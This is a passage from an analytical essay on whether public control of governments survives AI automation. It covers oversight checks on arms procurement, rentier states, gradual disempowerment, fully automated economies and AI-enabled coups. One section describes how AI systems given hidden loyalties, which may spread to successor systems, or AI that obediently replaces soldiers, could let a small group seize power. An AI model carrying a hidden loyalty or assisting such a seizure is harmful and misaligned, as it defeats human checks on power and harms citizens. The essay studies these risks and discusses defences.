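If Russia can order a drone in a week and Germany needs a committee vote, German officials have an obvious argument for dropping the vote. The earlier contest model, in which two states spend to win shares of a prize worth 100, helps to show when the argument is right. Suppose delays mean that each unit the accountable state spends does the work of only *e* units, and *r* = 1. If both governments were faithful to their citizens anyway, the accountable state's citizens net

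100 · (e / (1 + e))²

They net 25 with no delay (*e* = 1) and about 20 when *e* = 0.8, so a check that only adds delay is a loss.

Now suppose that without the check, officials in both states value winning twice as much as citizens do. Citizens then net nothing. If the check makes one state's officials faithful, its citizens net 100 · (e / (2 + e))², which is about 8 when *e* = 0.8 and 4 when *e* = 0.5. In this example, a check that works is worth keeping even if it halves the value of everything the state buys. The gain depends on the check changing what officials order, as the German committee's cap on the drones did and a report that nobody reads does not.

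The argument also assumes that less accountable states buy well. The Chinese army's search for corruption in its own purchasing gives some reason to doubt this. Autocracies can decide quickly, but they can also spend years paying for equipment that doesn't work, because nobody dares to report the problem.

Germany has loosened some of its rules since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In July 2025 the Green budget spokesman Sebastian Schäfer attacked the governing coalition for ending reports to parliament on arms spending. "Parliament is dramatically weakening itself", he wrote in *Abolition of reporting obligations* (2025). A government bill to speed up military purchasing went further by relaxing procurement law for ten years, with the aim of making the country fully ready to defend itself (Bareiß, Wiehle and colleagues, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, 2026).

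The €25 million vote is also under pressure. In September 2026 Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defence committee, proposed abolishing it and involving parliament earlier (*Röwekamp will Beschaffungsvorlagen abschaffen* (2026)). According to Großwald, he wants a new parliamentary body to oversee defence planning. Earlier involvement has some merit for AI, since the important choices about what a system should do come long before the contract. But a body that only discusses plans could not have capped the drone orders.

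These changes have motives besides rivalry. The Lobbyregister's *25-Millionen-Euro-Vorlagen inflationsbereinigen* (2025) records that a business association close to the Christian Democrats has lobbied to adjust the limit for inflation, which would be reasonable even if Russia posed no threat. Ministries also dislike writing reports, even in peacetime. The threat from Russia may mainly have given a better argument to people who already wanted fewer checks.

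Britain relaxed a rule more directly connected to AI. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 made it easier for the intelligence agencies to keep large sets of personal data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Officials had argued that the old safeguards slowed their work, including the training of machine-learning tools. A judge now approves a whole category of such data for a year, and the agencies can then add datasets to it themselves, making the first decision on whether people expected privacy.

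Rivalry may not always weaken checks on government. Social Democrats in the Bundestag used to resist putting any weapons on drones, and many changed their minds after 2022, but the legislature kept its power to refuse. The committee approved AI-guided attack drones and cut the ministry's plan in half on the same afternoon.

Ukraine has faced a harder test, because it is fighting for survival against a far less accountable state and has postponed its elections under martial law. On 22 July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a law that took away the independence of the country's two main anti-corruption agencies. His supporters said the agencies needed to be cleared of Russian influence. Thousands of people protested in the streets, European governments objected, and on 31 July parliament restored the agencies' independence. Two days later the agencies announced that they had uncovered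 a scheme in which officials bought drones and jamming equipment at inflated prices and took kickbacks of up to 30%.

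## Would public control survive if states no longer needed their citizens?

Ukraine's government backed down over the anti-corruption agencies within ten days, perhaps partly because it needed the protesters. Ukrainians fill the army, pay taxes and keep the ministries and courts running, and losing their support in wartime could soon have left the government short of soldiers. European governments, which were paying many of the bills, also objected, so it is hard to say which pressure mattered most. But a ruler who defies the public normally has to worry about strikes, unpaid taxes and troops who won't fire on protesters.

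*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states respond to citizens partly because they need their taxes, their service in the police and army, and their work in administration and law. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". The paper argues that AI could remove that need. A government could tax AI companies instead of wages, use drones and surveillance software instead of recruits, and let AI systems process claims, draft rules and judge cases. Each step might save money and improve the service, so states could stop needing their citizens without anyone planning it.

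Elections can reduce agency loss only if officials hold them, count the votes honestly and leave when they lose. Kulveit and colleagues ask what makes officials do these things.

### Soldiers, taxes and the vote

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built modern states largely as a by-product of preparing for war. Rulers needed men, money and supplies, and their subjects could hide these, refuse to hand them over or rebel. Rulers often used force, but they also bargained, and the bargains produced assemblies, courts and rights. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he had to summon it again to get money to fight the Scots, and its members demanded limits on his power.

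Other rulers got soldiers and labour without giving up much. Russia's tsars conscripted huge numbers of serfs, who had no say in government. Stalin needed the labour and grain of Soviet peasants but let millions of them starve. A state's need for its people gives them something to bargain with, but the state may terrorise them instead of bargaining.

Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage looked for a similar bargain in tax records. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), they compared 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most when they conscripted mass armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 15% in 1916 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to a sense of fairness, arguing that if the state takes ordinary men's labour and perhaps their lives, people think it should also take money from the rich, who may be profiting from the war. Giving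 more people the vote seems to have had much less effect on top tax rates.

According to research that von Knebel (2026) reviews in *Tearing at the Seams?*, European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, and governments found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights at the same time. Employers' need for educated workers may also have helped spread the vote. Von Knebel doubts that rulers extended the vote mainly because they feared an armed public, since countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But he left out revolutions and studied reforms that rulers led or helped along, so he was likely to find that rulers acted in their own interests.

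Rich countries have already stopped needing mass armies, and public control has survived. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and much of western Europe did so after the Cold War. Top tax rates fell, as Scheve and Stasavage would expect, but public social spending in the OECD countries rose from about 15% of output in 1980 to more than 20%. But their governments still needed taxpayers and clerks, so their experience is only a partial test.

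### Governments that live on oil

Oil-rich states give some idea of what happens when a government stops needing its people's taxes. A rentier state is funded by income from resources such as oil instead of taxes on its people's work. Its ruler can keep taxes low, hand out jobs and favours, and pay for a large police force, so citizens have less to bargain with.

People in such states can still fare very differently. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog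 think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did. Oman's figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

A state can provide good public services without giving its citizens control over it. Kuwait doesn't tax its citizens' incomes, and it gives them generous benefits and many government jobs. For decades it also had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf. In May 2024 the emir suspended that parliament for up to four years, but Kuwaitis kept their benefits.

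Researchers disagree about whether oil makes dictatorship more likely, a claim known as the political resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), objected that earlier studies mostly compared different countries over a fairly short time. Oil producers may differ from other countries in lasting ways, such as history or geography, that could explain both their reliance on oil and their politics. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using data that went back as far as 1800. Countries did not tend to become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in many of the tests they tended to become less so.

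Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. In outline, they estimated

change in democracy = β₁ · oil + β₂ · (oil × after 1980) + country and year effects

where β₁ is the effect of oil in the earlier period and β₂ is how much that effect changed afterwards. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s but a strongly negative effect after about 1980.

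From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, the countries without it did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the difference was fivefold. They attribute the change to governments not receiving most of the oil money until the 1970s. Seven large Western companies had kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until governments renegotiated contracts and nationalised the industry, with seizures peaking between 1973 and 1976.

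They also criticised how Haber and Menaldo judged individual countries. Haber and Menaldo classed 45 of 53 resource-reliant states as unharmed or even helped by their resources, because most had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had made much more progress, and a country can become somewhat freer and still be less free than it would have been without oil.

Andersen and Ross are convincing about the timing but less so about the cause. Many of the democracies founded after 1980 were in Latin America and eastern Europe, where military rule or Soviet power was collapsing, while many big oil producers were monarchies in the Middle East. Country and year effects can't fully account for a regional wave like that. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* takes the opposite approach, following 36 countries whose oil output peaked between 1960 and 2019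 and then fell for at least a decade. The date of a peak is hard to predict, which makes it less likely that politics explains both the decline in oil and the growth of democracy.

Even if the resource curse is real, it may not threaten established democracies. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) reviewed the research and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which doesn't mean that it brings down elected ones. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

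AI money, like oil money before the 1970s, might not reach the government. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a Britain in which machines do most of the work. Firms pay licence fees to the owners of the AI and deduct them from their taxable profits, and competition reduces the remaining profits to almost nothing, so ordinary corporation tax raises hardly any money. Such a government would be poor, rather than so rich that it no longer needed its people. The United States is more likely to become something like a rentier state, because most of the leading AI companies are based there.

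### When work stops paying for the state

Drago and Laine call the AI version of this problem the intelligence curse. If AI can do nearly every job more cheaply than people can, a government no longer gets its money back when it pays for schools, roads or help for the unemployed. According to their figures, the average OECD government got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes in 2022, whereas Norway got about 30% from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%. They expect countries with advanced AI to rely increasingly on taxes from AI companies and firms that use AI.

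Irwin, Wu and Barez use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to describe the loss of labour taxes. If α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. Suppose ε is 0.5. When capital receives 40% of income, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of output. When capital receives 90%, they can raise less than 10%, far below what any rich country's government spends now.

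Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken citizens more than oil has. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and its oil will eventually run out, so it has some reason to develop other industries. AI could replace those staff and, unlike oil, won't run out.

States may also have to copy rivals that spend less on their people. Drago and Laine take this argument from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, which holds that states can keep only social arrangements that survive competition with other states. Bronze, for example, was scarce, so a few warriors in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. If AI gives an advantage to states that neglect their people, rivalry between states will harm citizens in ways that voters in one country can't prevent alone. The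 evidence from the Bronze Age is thin, though, and much else changed over those centuries. Drago and Laine also accept that cultures and institutions can resist incentives for a long time.

### An economy without household demand

One objection is that companies need customers. If machines did all the work and nobody earned a wage, it seems that nobody could buy what the machines made, so the owners would have to keep households supplied with money to keep selling.

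The accounts can balance without households. Suppose machines produce goods worth 100 a year. Firms reinvest 60 in more machines, chips and power stations. The state taxes the remaining 40 and spends it on national power, for example on drones and satellites. Households consume nothing. Output then equals household consumption plus investment plus state purchases:

100 = 0 + 60 + 40

Incomes balance too. Firms pay no wages, so they receive the full 100, pay 40 in tax and keep 60. Every product has a buyer, because firms buy from each other and the state buys the rest.

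The accounts also balance if households receive something. The state could tax the same 40 and pass 30 of it to households, or the firms could pay 30 in dividends to households that own shares.

| Arrangement | Households consume | Firms reinvest | State buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxes go to national power | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| State transfers 30 to households | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Firms pay households 30 in dividends | 30 | 30 | 40 |

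Which of these happens is a political matter that depends on who sets taxes and transfers and who owns the firms. Nobody expects a country to reach the first arrangement exactly, because its people would starve, but a shortage of customers wouldn't prevent it.

In today's economy, feeding people is partly a cost of production. Workers who can't afford to eat or commute produce nothing, so a government that took everything from them would destroy its own revenue. Full automation would remove that reason for feeding people, though others, such as votes and conscience, would remain.

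A state whose economy supported households would fall behind a rival whose economy did not. Suppose two states each start with an output of 100 a year and tax 40% of it. Producing 1 unit a year takes 3 units of machinery, and a tenth of the machinery wears out annually, so each economy has 300 units of machinery and must spend 30 a year replacing it. In the first state, firms reinvest all 60 left after tax, including the 30 for replacement, and the economy grows by 10% a year. In the second, firms reinvest 40 and pay 20 to households, and the economy grows by about 3.3%. After ten years, the tax raises about 104 a year in the first state and about 56 in the second. If both states spent all of this on power, the first would win about 65% of the prize in the earlier contest model with *r* = 1. Paying households out of taxes instead would not slow growth, but it would halve the second state's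 spending on power from the beginning.

A faithful government might accept that disadvantage or seek an agreement with its rival to spend less. But a government would find it easier to leave its people's needs unmet if it no longer depended on them.

Some proposed taxes would also fail in such an economy. Irwin, Wu and Barez want a surcharge on AI use, which cloud computing companies would help collect by recording how much AI their customers use. To avoid discouraging investment, they would exempt AI that one business sells to another and tax only final use. This tax would raise almost no money if households bought nothing. They designed it for an earlier stage, when people have lost much of their income from work but still consume most of what is produced. They think an economy in which AI both produces and consumes appears only in the most extreme forecasts.

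Some wartime governments have taken a larger share of output than the 40 in this example. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States devoted about 40% of its output to the war, compared with about 3% for defence today. Britain devoted more than half, and Germany and the Soviet Union more still. All of them had to keep their workers alive, and they sometimes fed people according to how useful they were. In besieged Leningrad, where the authorities had very little food to share out, the daily bread ration fell in November 1941 to 250 grams for manual workers and 125 grams for office staff, children and other dependants.

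After the Second World War, American military spending fell below 5% of output by 1948. Voters wanted their sons home, and in early 1946 thousands of soldiers overseas demonstrated because the army was discharging them too slowly. A government with an automated army would not have faced demonstrations by its own troops.

### Orders that nobody refuses

Soldiers have also stopped people from seizing power. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. Their officers refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

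In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power illegally, which normally requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. A head of state could replace those people with AI systems built to obey him. A developer or an official might also give a system a hidden loyalty, which could spread to later systems that it helps to design. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far more capable than everyone else's and use it for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

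Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If obedient machines replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 81%. Real commanders watch each other and tend to join whichever side they expect to win, so the first figure may be much too low. But a plotter with machines would still have far fewer people to persuade or frighten.

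AI services of the kind Drexler describes wouldn't seize power for themselves, but they wouldn't object to helping a user seize it. Many people want military AI that follows orders reliably, and they are right to fear a weapon that chooses whom to fight for. But replacing soldiers with reliably obedient AI removes a check on power that existed without any law, which is that human soldiers can refuse orders.

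Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI that refuses to help with coups, and outside experts to audit it for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems. A coup is unlawful, so refusing to help with one would in principle be compatible with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. But it is hard to decide quickly enough which orders are lawful. If a president orders drones into a city and the state's governor calls the order illegal, the software has to follow somebody's judgement. It could wait for a court to rule, but that could also delay a legitimate response to an attack.

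Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone plotting it, so a law against coups wouldn't prevent it. But the two dangers are connected, because each ministry or police force that replaces staff with software to save money also reduces the number of people who could later refuse an unlawful order.

### Votes without bargaining power

Votes and courts don't automatically disappear when labour loses its value. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes letting AI systems run companies that people own. It answers the concern that this would disempower people by arguing that they could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

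Pensioners are fairly good evidence for this view. Most of them no longer work and few could fight, yet the US government spends more on their Social Security than on defence. They vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their payments. But workers have their own reasons to support these payments, since they have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. No democracy has tested whether the same generosity would last if almost nobody worked.

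A legal right also depends on officials who enforce it. A court can order a president to stop doing something, but it has no army. The president obeys partly because officials, soldiers and voters might turn against him if he didn't. If he needed fewer of them, he might disobey more often.

Norway is the standard example of strong institutions surviving resource wealth. It was a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption before it found oil, and it has invested the proceeds in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 a person. Drago and Laine contrast it with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people remain very poor despite vast mineral deposits. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essays objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that institutions explain their different outcomes.

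Norway also never stopped needing its people. About 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, much of it from taxes on wages and spending, and Norwegians still staff its army and ministries. Its success is good evidence that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but weaker evidence about how a democracy would fare if it could function without its citizens' work.

*Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* discusses research on a "protective belt" around democracy, made up of civil society, the rule of law and well-established parties. Some of this protection depends on work too. A trade union can pressure a government because its members can strike, and it pays its organisers out of its members' wages. Churches, newspapers and campaign groups depend much less on strikes, but they would still need people with money to give.

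Officials are citizens too, with friends and elderly parents of their own, and most officials in a democracy would be horrified by a balanced budget that left people hungry. This makes the extreme accounting example unlikely. But Equatorial Guinea's officials are also citizens, and most of their compatriots are still poor. In selectorate theory's terms, automation could also shrink the winning coalition, which would make private rewards more attractive to a leader than services for everyone.

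Very rich states might look after everyone simply because it had become cheap. If output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the country produces now. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would ease the problem, but they warn that "neither competitive pressures nor human greed have any intrinsic stopping point". People who lived comfortably on a government's goodwill would have little recourse if it stopped supporting them.

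### Who owns the machines?

Governments could claim some of the profits from AI while workers are still needed. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) recommends doing so early, before ownership and contracts become hard to change. Governments could use royalties, licence fees, shares in infrastructure or a public wealth fund. The paper cites Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi as examples of turning concentrated wealth into public assets. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, paid for by technology firms, to support workers and infrastructure, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such funds can pay for a great deal without giving the public any control, as in Abu Dhabi, where the hereditary ruler doesn't face elections.

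Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could make people more dependent on the state. The forum post *Automation and Political Power* makes a similar objection to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. If people have no other income, whoever controls the payments can threaten to stop them. The post suggests making everyone a co-owner of the economy, with a share that nobody can sell or transfer.

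Even a legal claim to a share can be weak. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, roughly halved the dividend during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut because the legislature must approve the payments each year. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and the winner had promised larger dividends. Alaskans could punish the people responsible because they still had competitive elections.

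The forum post also proposes a way to keep something like a general strike. Automated machines would contain a security chip that needed regular authorisation, and each person would hold a digital key. If more than a quarter of people withdrew their consent, the machines would stop. This would give citizens real bargaining power, but a large minority could shut down hospitals, and a foreign government might try to persuade them to do so. A ruler with obedient soldiers could also have the chips removed.

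### Early signs

If payments from a few AI companies begin to replace taxes on wages, that should give some warning that governments are becoming less dependent on their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and ordinary capital. Neither measure would settle whether public control would survive, since Norway has combined large oil revenues with democracy.

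How governments spend the money would be better evidence. If they invest in people mainly to get taxable workers, spending per pupil should fall as AI replaces workers, even in years when revenue is growing. If spending on schools, pensions and unemployed people does not fall as labour's share of income shrinks, voters probably have more influence over governments than Drago and Laine expect. Researchers would have to allow for AI making lessons cheaper, which could reduce school budgets without any loss to children.

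Researchers could count how many people in the security forces must agree before a government can use force at home. A police force might buy many drones and still need dozens of officers to approve a large operation. A law requiring AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, with independent tests of whether it does, would support the optimists' view. If governments removed both the officers who must approve operations and the AI's refusals, the pessimists would have a strong case.

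The best evidence that public control can survive would be a government that leaves office after losing an election, even though AI companies supply most of the state's revenue and machines do most of its policing. That would show that votes can work when the state no longer relies on its citizens for money or enforcement. No country is close to those conditions. Waiting for that evidence would be risky, because if votes stopped working, citizens would have little left to bargain with. It is safer to settle who taxes and owns AI while governments still depend on taxing people's wages.
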